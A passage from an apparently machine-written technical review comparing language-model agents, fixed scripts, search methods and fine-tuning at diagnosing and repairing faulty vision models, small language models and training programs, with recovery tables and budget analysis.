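They also recorded in advance which fault types the library covered and how many repairs they expected in each round.

### A flipped kernel and its exact inverse

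A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. Some software applies a kernel as stored, while other software first rotates it 180 degrees. A converter that confuses the two conventions turns a kernel with rows (1 2 3), (4 5 6), (7 8 9) into one with rows (9 8 7), (6 5 4), (3 2 1).

Flipping the kernel a second time restores it. The agent had to submit numbers to add to the stored weights, so the correct edit is

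**edit = flipped copy of the stored weights − stored weights**

In the top-left corner this gives 1 − 9 = −8, and adding −8 to the stored 9 restores the original 1. Once somebody knows which layers have flipped kernels, the repair needs no data or training.

Finding those layers is harder. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance that each channel of activations had during training. The agent can measure the same quantities on new images and compare them. In its simplest form, the comparison is

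**deviation of a layer = median over its channels of |log(measured variance / stored variance)|**

If nothing is wrong, the ratio is close to 1 and the deviation is close to 0. If the measured variance is typically double the stored one, the deviation is about 0.69. A fault also disturbs the layers after it, so the agent should suspect the first layer with an unusual deviation. It still has to work out what kind of damage would produce that disturbance.

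Li and colleagues scored each edit on images that the agent never saw:

**recovery = (score after the edit − score with the fault) / (score without the fault − score with the fault)**

Suppose a classifier's accuracy is normally 80%, a fault lowers it to 40%, and an edit raises it to 76%. The edit regains 36 of the 40 lost points, so its recovery is 0.9. A recovery of at least 0.8 counts as a repair, and a negative recovery means the edit made the model worse. The score exaggerates changes in accuracy when the fault is small. If a fault lowers accuracy by two points and a method lowers it by ten more, the recovery is −5. Full fine-tuning had a median recovery of −5.05 on one set of mild faults in ViT-B/16, which makes the damage sound worse than it was.

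### Covered and held-out faults

The table shows median recoveries for some of the faults in the first classification and segmentation rounds.

| Model and fault | In the script library? | Agent | Try-all | Entropy minimisation | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, reversed colour channels | Yes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50, noise in some weight rows | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
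| ResNet-50, flipped kernels | No | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, weights in the wrong axis order | No | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| ViT-B/16, flipped kernels | No | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | −0.62 |
| DeepLabV3, inverted image | No | 1.00 | 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.61 |
| DeepLabV3, flipped kernels | No | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

On faults that the library covers, the agent adds nothing. This affects how to interpret demonstrations that don't compare the agent with a script. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a 27-billion-parameter model repair a damaged copy of itself, told only that some values were corrupt. The damage was noise written over a few rows of one matrix. In Li and colleagues' vision models, a script that zeroes unusually large rows recovers 0.94 to 1.00 of the loss from that kind of fault. Li and colleagues conclude only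 that somebody should try a script on the language model, not that one would have worked.

Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, ran such a comparison with weaker agents. On a damaged vision model with 86 million parameters, a fixed script succeeded in all five trials and took about a second. Agents built on models of 8 and 27 billion parameters each succeeded in three, and the larger one took nearly two minutes. Yao then gave the 27-billion-parameter model the script's own repair tools. It picked the right tool, or sequence of tools, in 6 of 18 trials, while a fixed decision rule did so in 15. But Yao had built the tools for every kind of damage in the test except a backdoor, which accounted for all three of the rule's failures.

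On held-out faults, Li and colleagues' agent usually did far better than both the library and fine-tuning. It repaired 41 of 42 classifiers in the first round and 14 of 24 in the second. The second round withheld the information that a fault existed, but it also introduced milder faults and models with two faults. Either change could explain the drop, so the drop doesn't measure the value of knowing that a fault exists.

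Generic methods did better than the agent in some of these harder cases. One fault shuffled some of the 256 channels entering a layer of ResNet-50. An agent that diagnoses the shuffle still has to work out the right order from noisy statistics. The three agents recovered 0.92, 0.37 and 0.47, while entropy minimisation had a median of 0.72. In DeepLabV3, with a shuffled layer and a flipped kernel, the agents reached 0.52, 0.77 and 0.70. None of them found the flipped kernel, apparently because the larger fault hid it. Full fine-tuning reached 0.62 without finding either fault.

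### The script written afterwards

A library chosen in advance shows what an engineer might have had ready, but not whether the diagnosis really needs an agent. After the six main rounds, Li and colleagues therefore wrote the best script they could, using what they knew about the fault families and about the agents' solutions. It works as follows:

1. Run 50 unlabelled images through the model, compute the deviation of each normalisation layer and mark the worst layers as suspects.
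2. List possible repairs, such as undoing an inverted image, a shift in the class numbers or, in each suspect layer, flipped kernels.
3. Score each repair on 40 labelled images and the best five on 100.
4. Accept the best if it gains at least one point on each half of the 200 labelled images, then look for another fault, up to three times in all.

Of the 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, the script repaired 30 and the agent 33. Neither changed any of the six fault-free models. The agent did better on three mild segmentation faults and one shuffled layer in the detector. The script did better on a detector with six flipped layers, whose fault an agent had failed to locate in 36 calls. The script found it immediately because its list included flipping all the kernels in that part of the network.

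Li and colleagues describe this script as an upper bound on what a script could have done. Its writers could not have known more, since they had already seen the faults and how agents solved them, but someone might still write a better script, and the agent did slightly better on the same models. The script could also try as many as fifty candidate repairs in one pass, whereas the rules barred the agent from searching by repeated forward calls. Li and colleagues say the comparison was not fair and was not meant to be. Even so, the result shows that diagnosing these particular faults does not require an agent.

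### Five new flaw families

They then built five kinds of fault that no script covered and no agent had encountered in the earlier rounds. For each kind, they ran the agent, the unchanged script and the generic methods on three faulty copies of DeepLabV3. The agent correctly diagnosed and repaired all 15 copies, using a median of four forward calls, while the script repaired 4.

| New fault | Agent | Script written for earlier faults | Try-all | Full fine-tuning |
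|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer's weights multiplied by −1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Kernels shifted by one position | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Input channels in reverse order | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Three pairs of classes exchanged | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Normalisation weights and biases exchanged | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The agents built a different test for each fault. When a layer's weights had the wrong sign, the agents found that the average input to the next normalisation layer was the negative of the stored average, while the variance matched. For the exchanged classes, they compared the output layer with an auxiliary output layer used only in training.

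The table also shows that fine-tuning, without being told about any of these faults, roughly matched the script on two families and clearly beat it on the other three. The count of 15 against 4 leaves this out. A script built for known faults helps little with an unfamiliar one, whereas fine-tuning usually recovers part of the loss whatever the cause. If the experiment had covered only the familiar families, the script would have looked like a good replacement for the agent and a much better choice than fine-tuning.

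Li and colleagues chose the new faults knowing what the script could do, which favours the agent. They acknowledge this, and add that five more entries in the script would repair all five families. They conclude only that somebody has to tell a script what to look for, whereas the agent did not need to be told. That seems right, but there are two further reasons not to generalise from 15 out of 15. All the new faults were clean transformations with exact inverses, and all were in DeepLabV3, a model on which the agent had already done well.

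The faults were also "new" to the agent only in a limited sense. Nobody had shown them to it in the experiment, but Opus 5.5 was presumably trained on a lot of text about bugs in image-processing code, including sign errors and kernels that are off by one. Holding out a family of faults can't remove this general engineering knowledge, and fine-tuning doesn't use it.

### What reference statistics were worth

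The agent can learn what normal activations look like from the stored means and variances. ViT-B/16 has no comparable statistics, and all four faults the agent missed in the second classification round were in that model.

Li and colleagues tested whether the missing statistics were the cause by repeating the twelve faulty ViT cases from that round under two conditions. The agent worked as before in one condition, and in the other it also received activation statistics from the fault-free model, measured on different images.

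| Fault in ViT-B/16 | Repaired without the statistics | Repaired with them |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring blocks exchanged | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Some channels shuffled | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Inverted image and wrong axis order | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Shuffled channels and flipped kernel | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The statistics doubled the number of repairs from four to eight, reduced the number of overlooked faults from four to none, and cut the median number of forward calls from 11 to 6. Twelve cases is a small sample, and results vary between runs. The first run without the statistics repaired five of the same twelve cases rather than four, but that difference of one repair is much smaller than the gain of four with the statistics.

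This is the experiment's clearest evidence that side information belongs in the budget. Both groups of agents had the same model, the same images and the same 50 calls, so their budgets would be equal if only compute were counted. But one group also had measurements that require access to a working copy of the model.

Giving both sides the same statistics is fair, but the statistics helped the other methods much less. Three scripts that used them repaired none of the twelve faulty models, and their best recovery was 0.46. One script lowered the accuracy of all three fault-free models. A simple detector built on the statistics flagged all twelve faulty models and one fault-free model, so the scripts failed mainly at finding the exact cause and its inverse.

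### Failures on the detector

The normalisation statistics stored in Faster R-CNN don't describe its own activations. When Li and colleagues replaced them with fresh measurements, the fault-free detector's average precision, the usual score for object detection, fell from 0.38 to about 0.12. The stored values are therefore a misleading reference for an agent that compares them with measured values in this model.

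The agent repaired only 7 of 15 faulty detectors. It failed on all three with flipped kernels, a fault it had repaired every time it occurred alone in the classifiers and in DeepLabV3. In two of these three runs, the agent measured a score within sampling noise of the healthy-model score it had been given, and declared the detector fault-free after five calls in one run and three in the other. A higher call limit wouldn't have helped, since each run left at least 45 calls unused. In the third run, the agent recognised that something was wrong, used 36 calls, and then tried to repair a fault that did not exist, which had no effect on the score.

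Three other detectors had some of their normalisation statistics reset. The agents diagnosed this correctly but recovered only 0.59 to 0.72, because the original values came from training images they did not have. This was still about twice what try-all recovered.

Faults in how the detector reported its results were much easier. All six agents repaired these perfectly. In one type, somebody had added a constant to the detector's score for "background". Two of the three agents found it without using labels, by reasoning about how training works. For each class, a training step changes a stored number called the bias in proportion to

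**predicted probability − 1 if the class is correct, or − 0 if it is not**

The predicted probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one class is correct, so the changes to the biases add up to zero. If the biases start near zero, ordinary gradient descent leaves their sum near zero. The agents found a sum of 6.03, mostly in the background entry, and subtracted it. The true constant was 6. Fine-tuning the last layer recovered 0.67 from the same fault, and fine-tuning all the weights recovered nothing.

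The misleading statistics plausibly explain the failures inside the network, but Li and colleagues did not test this by supplying correct statistics, as they had for ViT-B/16. One segmentation result also shows that the agent can sometimes repair a model without a reference. They flipped the kernels in six layers of DeepLabV3 and then re-measured all the statistics, so that stored and measured values agreed. The agents still repaired all three models, by noticing that the pattern of large and small weights in those kernels was reversed compared with the rest of the network. Each agent needed 47 or 48 of its 50 calls, so with a limit of 40 they might well have repaired none of the models.

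### False alarms and predictions made in advance

The 21 fault-free models test whether a method damages a working model. The agent edited none of them. The generic methods cannot detect that a model has no fault, and they damaged working models. Full fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of fault-free classifiers by 1.9 to 13 percentage points.

The agent raised no false alarms in 21 runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 13%, even if the runs are independent. An agent can also avoid false alarms by rarely reporting any fault, so this result should be considered together with the 12 faulty models that the agent declared healthy. None of the 12 had usable reference statistics.

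The comparison is also unnecessarily harsh on fine-tuning. The agent could test its edit on labelled images and submit nothing if the score fell. The fine-tuning control had one fixed learning rate and number of passes for each task, and Li and colleagues describe no check that would have kept the original weights if training made them worse. A competent engineer would set aside some of the labelled images for such a check. The check would remove much of the harm and most of the large negative recoveries, but it would not raise a recovery of 0.3 enough to count as a repair.

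The researchers wrote down predictions before each round, which helps a reader judge whether they arranged the test to suit their conclusion. They list 21 wrong predictions. In eight of these, the agents did better than predicted, including on the five new families, where the researchers expected 9 to 12 repairs. Some others were too optimistic, such as the prediction that at least two of the three flipped-kernel detectors would be repaired. The researchers also predicted that try-all would recover at most 0.4 from every new fault, but it exceeded that on three of the five. A log that researchers keep themselves is weaker evidence than a public registration, but this one includes errors in both directions.

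### What the comparison did not charge for

The 50-call limit covers only the vision model. The agent and fine-tuning have budgets of similar size when measured in Yao's unit, in which training on one image counts as three forward passes. Ten rounds of fine-tuning on 500 images come to 15,000 forward passes. The agent's limit on the same classifiers was 25,000, though it usually used much less.

The costs are not similar once the language model is included. Li and colleagues did not measure the model's cost, and say only that an agent run takes minutes to an hour of model calls, while a script takes seconds to minutes. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page lists $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens reread from a cache. At those prices, a run with 250,000 new input tokens, 100,000 output tokens and 10 million tokens reread from the cache would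 cost $5.

That example is in line with a related experiment in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026). Agents edited small language models to perform simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, and were also allowed 50 runs of the edited model. Runs with GPT-6 Astra cost about $1 each, and those with the other three agents, including Opus 5.5, cost $4 to $7. At $4 to $7 each, Li and colleagues' 183 runs would have cost roughly $730 to $1,280. Leaving out this cost favours the agent. An expense of $5 per model is trivial for someone with one important model but serious for someone who checks thousands.

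They reply that one should use a script when the kind of fault is known and an agent when it isn't, provided that the model has a trustworthy reference and a harmful edit would have serious consequences. They also suggest using agent runs to discover which checks to add to a script, which would spread the work of one diagnosis over many later repairs.

Fine-tuning had an advantage because it could use gradients and the agent could not. The labelled images are a more complicated case. Both sides had the same ones, but fine-tuning could train on them repeatedly, whereas the agent could mainly use them to measure a score and choose between a few edits. With only 200 to 500 images, fine-tuning may have had too little data to do well. However, it cannot be used at all without labelled images from the failing system, while some of the agents' repairs needed no labels.

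The agent's prior knowledge gives it an advantage that nobody has a good way to account for in a budget. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, without any way to run them. It correctly recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs. When Ahmed changed the order of the output classes, the model still found which outputs belonged together, but it misinterpreted every pair it tried to interpret, apparently because it had relied on the familiar order.

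In a further round, Li and colleagues fine-tuned DeepLabV3 privately and shuffled its internal channels without changing its behaviour, so that the agent could not rely on remembered weights. The agent repaired 8 of 9 faulty models, compared with 9 of 9 for the same faults in the public version. Its success is therefore unlikely to come from memorising particular weights, though they concede that it could still draw on general knowledge of what such networks look like.

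Skianis and Likas roughly measured how much an agent's own knowledge contributes. They gave agents and fine-tuning the same 16 examples of each task. The agents' completed runs averaged 88.5% to 93.0% accuracy, against 86.5% to 88.2% for fine-tuning, but in about half of their runs the agents wrote extra examples from their own knowledge. Adding those examples to the fine-tuning data raised fine-tuning's accuracy to between 88.2% and 90.7%, and restricting two of the agents to the original 16 lowered theirs to 85.8% and 81.0%. The agents' advantage had therefore come largely from extra data they wrote themselves. A repair contest could use the same two controls.

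Finally, Li and colleagues ruled out the remedy they recommend trying first, which is to compare the faulty copy's weights and outputs with those of the original model. When the original is available, this comparison locates most conversion errors directly, and they say that neither an agent nor their scripts are needed.

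## Equal numbers of trials: repairing small language models and faulty training programs

Li and colleagues let their script search dozens of candidate repairs but barred their agent from searching by trial and error, which makes the two hard to compare. One remedy is to let every method test the same number of candidates. Two studies used roughly this kind of budget, one for repairing damaged language models and the other for repairing faulty neural network training programs.

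### A planted fault in five small language models

*Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* studies five deliberately damaged models with 70 million to 500 million parameters. Three of them (SmolLM2, Pythia and Qwen2.5) generate text, and the other two (BERT and PubMedBERT) fill in a missing word. The task was to supply an adjective such as "hot" or "cold". Each question opened with a distracting clause and then named the object to describe. Every opening clause appeared equally often with each of two opposite answers, so a model that used only the clause could get at most half the questions right.

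To plant the fault, the researchers chose two layers and changed 64 columns of one weight matrix in each. They added a multiple of a single direction v to every chosen column:

**damaged column = original column + s × v**

The number s differs between columns. The direction v pushes the model's output towards words of hesitation and away from the correct adjectives. In the three text-generating models, accuracy fell from 70–77% to about 2% or less.

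The repair estimates the harmful direction, called u, and removes whatever points along it:

**repaired column = damaged column − u(u · damaged column)**

This is a projection, like the edit W(I − uuᵀ) for the shop's chatbot, but it removes a direction from the matrix's output rather than its input, and only in selected columns.

A projection doesn't usually undo the damage exactly. Suppose a column was originally (1, 2) and the damage added (3, 0), which makes it (4, 2). If u is (1, 0), the edit produces (0, 2), which removes the original 1 along with the damage. Subtracting (3, 0) would have restored the column, but a repairer doesn't know what the damage was. The researchers measured the remaining error as the distance between the repaired and original weights divided by the size of the damage, which is 1/3 in this example. The best edits to the text-generating models left an error of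 about 0.07.

### Choosing among projections

An external language model, the editor, chose which projection to apply. It received the damaged model's answers to eight questions, statistics about its weights and activations, and a ranking of the layers that looked most unusual. It then chose up to four layers, the number of columns, the strength of the edit and a recipe for estimating u, and a program did all the calculations. One recipe compares activations at the point where the model has to answer with activations earlier in the prompt. Another uses only the weights to find a direction shared by the largest columns.

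Each trial tested one candidate edit on 32 development questions. The editor was allowed up to five trials and was told to make at least three. In the main experiment, it always made three.

The editor's competitors chose from similar projections. Two fixed rules each applied one recipe without any trials. A script tried three fixed candidates and kept the best. Random search tried five combinations of layers and strengths. A Bayesian optimiser tested three varied candidates, fitted a statistical model to predict the scores of untested ones, and used its last two trials on the most promising. Its candidate layers came from the same kind of inspection data that the editor had, so the optimiser wasn't blind in the sense used here.

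The table shows accuracy on 64 sealed questions, averaged over three versions of the fault.

| Method | Trials | SmolLM2 | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged model | – | 75.0% | 70.3% | 76.6% |
| Damaged model | – | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed rule using activations | 0 | 74.5% | 66.1% | 54.2% |
| Fixed rule using weights | 0 | 74.5% | 0% | 76.6% |
| Script with three candidates | 3 | 74.0% | 66.1% | 75.0% |
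| Editor (language model) | 3 | 74.5% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| Bayesian optimiser | 5 | 74.5% | 0% | 76.6% |
| Random search | 5 | 39.6% | 0% | 1.6% |

The editor and the optimiser tied on SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5. On Pythia, the editor scored about 66% and the optimiser 0%. A fixed rule that used no trials did as well as the editor, to within one correct answer out of 192, so the editor's lead over the optimiser is not strong evidence that a language model chooses better edits.

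The editor's first candidate had the same average score as the activation-based rule on all five models, so the editor probably began with much the same edit. Later trials helped substantially in only one of the three Qwen2.5 sessions, where the first candidate got 12.5% of the development questions right. The editor kept the same layers and columns but switched to the weight-based recipe, which raised the score to 78.1%. The switch was sensible, but a script that tried both recipes could have made it too. The three-candidate script tried both, and it finished within two percentage points of the editor on all three text-generating models.

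The optimiser's failure on Pythia also depended on how many columns were damaged. When the researchers damaged 32 columns in each layer instead of 64, the optimiser scored 68.8% and the activation-based rule only 6.3%. With five trials and a large space of possible edits, a search can easily miss the few that work.

The main test provides little evidence about how well the methods repair BERT and PubMedBERT, because the damage barely lowered their scores there. The damage did more harm on a second test with different sentence structures and distracting clauses, where it cut BERT's accuracy from 53% to 13%. The editor and the weight-based rule both brought it back to 50%, while the optimiser reached 35%. For PubMedBERT, one of the fixed rules scored 65% on this test and the editor 54%.

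### How much three faults can show

The researchers used three versions of the main fault for each model, all in the same two layers. They compared methods with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sign and size of the difference in each pair of results. Three pairs allow only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. The 66-point gap on Pythia has that p-value. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 would take at least six versions.

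A p-value of 0.25 is no reason to doubt that the optimiser fails on this particular fault, since it scored zero on all three versions and on two extra ones. The small sample matters more for generalising to other faults. The researchers tried several variations on SmolLM2, but only one version of each:

| Fault in SmolLM2 | Editor | Script with five candidates | Bayesian optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
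| 256 damaged columns | 73.4% | 73.4% | 0% |
| Four directions instead of one | 73.4% | 76.6% | 56.2% |
| Four damaged layers | 76.6% | 71.9% | 29.7% |

The editor far outperforms the optimiser but not the script. The paper describes the optimiser as searching over two layers, while the editor and the script could edit four. On the last fault, the optimiser therefore had as many trials as the others but couldn't have tested a complete repair.

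### Separating the edit from the choice of edit

A successful repair needs an operator, which is the kind of edit available, and a selector, which decides where and how to apply it. If one side has both a better operator and a language model as selector, its score doesn't show which of them helped.

Another experiment in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* separates the two. The researchers damaged each of the five models in three ways at once: they altered an attention head (a component that moves information between words), rescaled two matrices, and added a harmful direction to some columns. A projection on columns can repair only the third kind of damage. They then supplied two more operators, one for each of the other two.

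| Operators and selector | Mean accuracy, five models |
|---|---|
| No repair | 24.9% |
| Column projection only, fixed rule | 25.3% |
| Column projection only, optimiser with five trials | 25.3% |
| All three operators, script with three candidates | 71.2% |
| All three operators, language model with three candidates | 71.2% |

The wider set of operators raised accuracy by 46 percentage points over no repair. Replacing the script with a language model did not raise it further. The searches limited to column projections would still have failed with any number of extra trials, because their candidates couldn't repair most of the damage.

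The researchers also caused three failures through bad training: fine-tuning on unrelated text, using too high a learning rate, and training on examples with the wrong labels. On these failures, a script with up to five trials changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas fine-tuning raised it to between 72% and 77%. The projections had worked so well in the main experiment partly because the researchers had planted a kind of fault that projections can remove.

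The choice of where to edit can still matter a great deal. *REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) repaired groups of errors in an image classifier. It gives each weight a suspiciousness score based on the weight's effect on the output and on how certain neurons behave when the classifier is wrong. A search procedure then tries new values for the most suspicious weights. Adjusting 472 weights selected this way corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors on average, compared with 8.3% when the 472 weights were selected at random. Selecting the weights took about 18 seconds of an eight-minute repair.

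In the same experiment, an older method, Arachne, corrected only 17.1% of the errors, but it selected just 11 weights on average. Ishimoto and colleagues therefore built a variant of Arachne that can select any number of weights, and compared it with RepTran on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines errors corrected with correct answers preserved. With 472 weights each, RepTran scored 0.914 and the Arachne variant 0.908 on one dataset, and 0.814 and 0.811 on the other. Most of the original gap apparently came from the number of weights each method could change. With only 11 weights each, RepTran was clearly ahead on the first dataset, at 0.494 against 0.263, so a good selection method helps most when few weights can be changed.

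### Fine-tuning on 32 examples

The language-model study also included blind retraining by LoRA fine-tuning for 25 steps on 32 correctly answered questions. On four of the five models, this beat every direct edit on the main test, scoring 97% on BERT, 84% on PubMedBERT, 87% on SmolLM2 and 90% on Qwen2.5. It scored 0% on Pythia.

The four high scores are all well above those of the undamaged models, so fine-tuning taught the models the adjective task as well as helping them work around the damage. Training the undamaged models on the same 32 examples would show how much of the gain came from ordinary learning.

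Fine-tuning also did more harm to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. SmolLM2's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 66 before the damage, 66 after the editor's repair and 184 after LoRA fine-tuning. When LoRA followed the editor's repair, perplexity was 68 and accuracy on the task rose to 95%. If both accuracy and perplexity matter, repairing first and then fine-tuning was the best option for this model.

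How much the initial repair helped depended on how long the fine-tuning lasted. In the table, "repair first" means the activation-based rule.

| Model and method | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, LoRA alone | 87.0% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| SmolLM2, repair first | 92.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA alone | 89.6% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5, repair first | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
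| Pythia, LoRA alone | 0% | 0% | 19.8% |
| Pythia, repair first | 55.7% | 83.3% | 84.4% |

On SmolLM2, 25 more steps of training removed the accuracy advantage of repairing first. On Pythia, the repair was still essential at 100 steps. A comparison that stopped at 25 steps would have shown a benefit on all three models, but not whether it was temporary or lasting.

The Pythia results at 25 steps are also very uneven. After one version of the fault, repair followed by LoRA produced the correct first word for 81% of test questions but only 7 valid answers out of 64, because most outputs became repetitive after the first word. The researchers chose training settings mainly by first-word accuracy, while the final test also penalised repetition. A better rule for choosing settings might have improved the fine-tuning results without extra training.

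The two sides also had different information. LoRA trained directly on 32 correct answers. The editor never saw the correct answers to its eight diagnostic questions, but each trial gave it a score computed from 32 labelled development questions. Counting trials doesn't make these two kinds of information comparable.

### A name that can give away the fault

When a session started, the software returned an identifier for the fault family. The paper warns that this identifier can reveal how many columns are damaged or how many directions the damage has. For example, the researchers' name for the three-part fault contains "AttnHead", "Scale" and "MLP", which describe all three kinds of damage. An editor that read such a name would have part of the diagnosis before its first trial.

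Some evidence suggests that the editor didn't exploit these names in the additional SmolLM2 sessions. When 256 columns were damaged, it started by editing 64 columns and got 10 of the 64 test questions right. When four layers were damaged, it started by editing two. An editor that knew the extent of the damage would probably have started with a larger edit.

The software also gave the editor access to the final test and didn't stop it from making further proposals after seeing a test result. The researchers found no sign that the editor did this. Organisers can easily prevent both problems by labelling faults with random numbers and running the final test on a machine that the editor can't reach.

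### Random search on faulty training programs

In the second study, the flaw was in the program that trains a model. Before training begins, somebody chooses the program's many settings, called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, the learning rate and the loss function, which defines what counts as an error. A bad choice can produce a model that barely learns. Repairing the program means changing the settings and training a new model. The study shows clearly how the size of a search budget affects a comparison, although it does not involve model repair as defined here, and nobody looks inside a trained model to find the cause of the flaw.

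*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) tested repairs on 30 faulty programs. Twenty-one were versions of working programs with one harmful change each. The other nine came from questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and had up to five faults each.

They compared four kinds of method:

- Random search tries random combinations of settings.
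- HEBO and BOHB are optimisers that use earlier results to choose the next combination.
- AutoTrainer watches training for known symptoms, such as unstable gradients, and tries a fixed list of remedies.
- A language model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo) receives the program and a description of the task, and proposes all the settings at once.

The main budget for the searches was 20 times the faulty program's training time. This is close to a budget of 20 training runs, but a candidate that trains for twice as long uses twice as much of it. The language models made a single proposal without testing it. Kim and colleagues ran each method ten times and used separate halves of the test data to guide the search and to score the result.

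They measured success with an improvement rate, which works like Li and colleagues' recovery score, except that 1 means doing as well as the known fix. In one program that classifies news stories, the fault lowered accuracy from 82% to 51%. Random search brought it to 56% on average, regaining 5 of the 31 lost points, a rate of 0.16. GPT-4 brought it to 81%, a rate of 0.97.

| Method | Median improvement rate | Programs significantly improved, out of 30 |
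|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 28 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.0 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 | 28 |
| HEBO | 0.55 | 19 |
| Random search | 0.55 | 17 |
| BOHB | 0.45 | 19 |
| AutoTrainer | 0.18 | 10 |

AutoTrainer's count is low partly because it could be applied to only 21 of the programs. Even so, random search did better than this tool built for the purpose, and about as well as two advanced optimisers, HEBO and BOHB. The papers introducing HEBO and BOHB had found them better than random search. Kim and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their programs had more settings, an average of 15 compared with six in the earlier tests. An optimiser can learn very little from 20 training runs when it has 15 settings to adjust.

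### More time for the search

The language models' lead shrank when the searches got more time. Random search significantly improved 14 programs with a budget of 10 training times, 17 with 20, and 23 with 50, which reduced its gap to the language models from 14 programs to 5. At 50 training times, HEBO moved slightly ahead of random search and gave more consistent results. AutoTrainer hardly benefited because it had soon tried everything on its list.

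A simple model explains why extra trials help random search. If each random candidate has probability p of being good enough, the chance of finding at least one in n trials is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each random trial independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% after 10 trials, 64% after 20 and 92% after 50. A method whose first proposal works 64% of the time therefore does about as well as 20 random trials. It looks excellent compared with 10 random trials but poor compared with 50.

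These programs often had many possible fixes. In a separate search of up to 48 hours per planted fault, Kim and colleagues found an average of 69 alternative sets of settings that did at least as well as the known repair. Random search can succeed in such cases without identifying what was wrong. Successful repairs by both random search and the optimisers typically changed 80% to 90% of the settings.

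The language models don't seem to have diagnosed the faults either. The 21 planted faults were in only four programs, and each language model's results were identical for every fault in the same program. GPT-4, for example, scored 81% on all seven versions of the news classifier. The researchers designed the prompt to work without knowledge of the fault, and when they included the faulty settings in a preliminary test, the models' answers barely changed. The models were apparently recommending good settings for a familiar task, whatever the fault.

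This makes the result much weaker evidence of diagnosis. It also makes the count of 28 successes out of 30 misleading. There were only 13 different programs, four with planted faults and nine from the forum, and the language models improved 11 of them.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the language models' training data may have included some of the programs, but reply that it cannot have included the planted faults. This doesn't address the problem if the models reproduced good settings from their training data regardless of the fault. That data very probably included good settings for recognising handwritten digits and classifying Reuters news stories, since both are standard exercises. On one program from the forum, which predicts a number, BOHB reduced the average error from 7.20 to 0.49, while GPT-4 reduced it only to 4.16.

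Prior knowledge can still help repair a broken program. On a larger image classifier with 27 settings, neither random search nor the two optimisers improved any of the three faulty versions within 20 training times, but GPT-4 brought all three close to the original accuracy. A fairer test of what the language model contributes would let random search draw from settings that people commonly use for the same kind of task, instead of from the whole range.

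### What a trial count measures

A trial count is a good measure of how many chances a method had to succeed by luck. It is easy to check, doesn't depend on computer speed, and prevents one side from testing fifty candidates while the other tests one. It works best when every side chooses from the same candidates and each trial takes about the same amount of work, as in the comparison between the editor and the three-candidate script.

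Trials can differ enormously in how much compute they use. Even for the language model acting as editor, *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* states that five trials "are not a full compute budget", because the count leaves out the inspection runs and the matrix decompositions used to estimate directions. It also leaves out the editor's own computation, which can't be worked out afterwards because the session records don't include the editor's model name and version.

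*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods, running each three times on every dataset it could handle. One method, INNER, is an interpretability-based method that probes a network for neurons that contribute to errors and adjusts them. Another, Apricot, trains about 20 additional models on parts of the training data and uses them to decide how to change the weights. On a classifier of handwritten digits, Apricot corrected more than 70% of the errors and INNER corrected 22%, but Apricot took almost 14 hours and INNER took 35 seconds.

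Retraining won easily per run on this classifier, but the comparison per hour is much less clear, because INNER could have run about 1,400 times in the time Apricot took to run once. The extra runs wouldn't necessarily have helped, since INNER also broke some correct answers and slightly lowered overall accuracy, and repeating the same method may just produce the same repair. A one-hour limit would have excluded Apricot altogether and so changed the winner.

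Extra trials can also do harm when the development set is small. The editor chose between candidates using 32 questions. For an edit with a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error of that score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 32), or about 7.7 percentage points, so differences of a few points between candidates are mostly noise. In two of the five additional SmolLM2 sessions, the editor's first candidate got 49 of the 64 test questions right, but the editor replaced it with one that got 47.

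The same problem appeared when the researchers applied projections to models they had not damaged. They tested five edit strengths, including zero (no edit), on 16 development questions. Before editing, Pythia answered 10 of 96 test questions correctly. In three attempts with different development questions, the chosen edits reduced this to 8, 5 and 5.

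## Counting the investigators' time: auditing games

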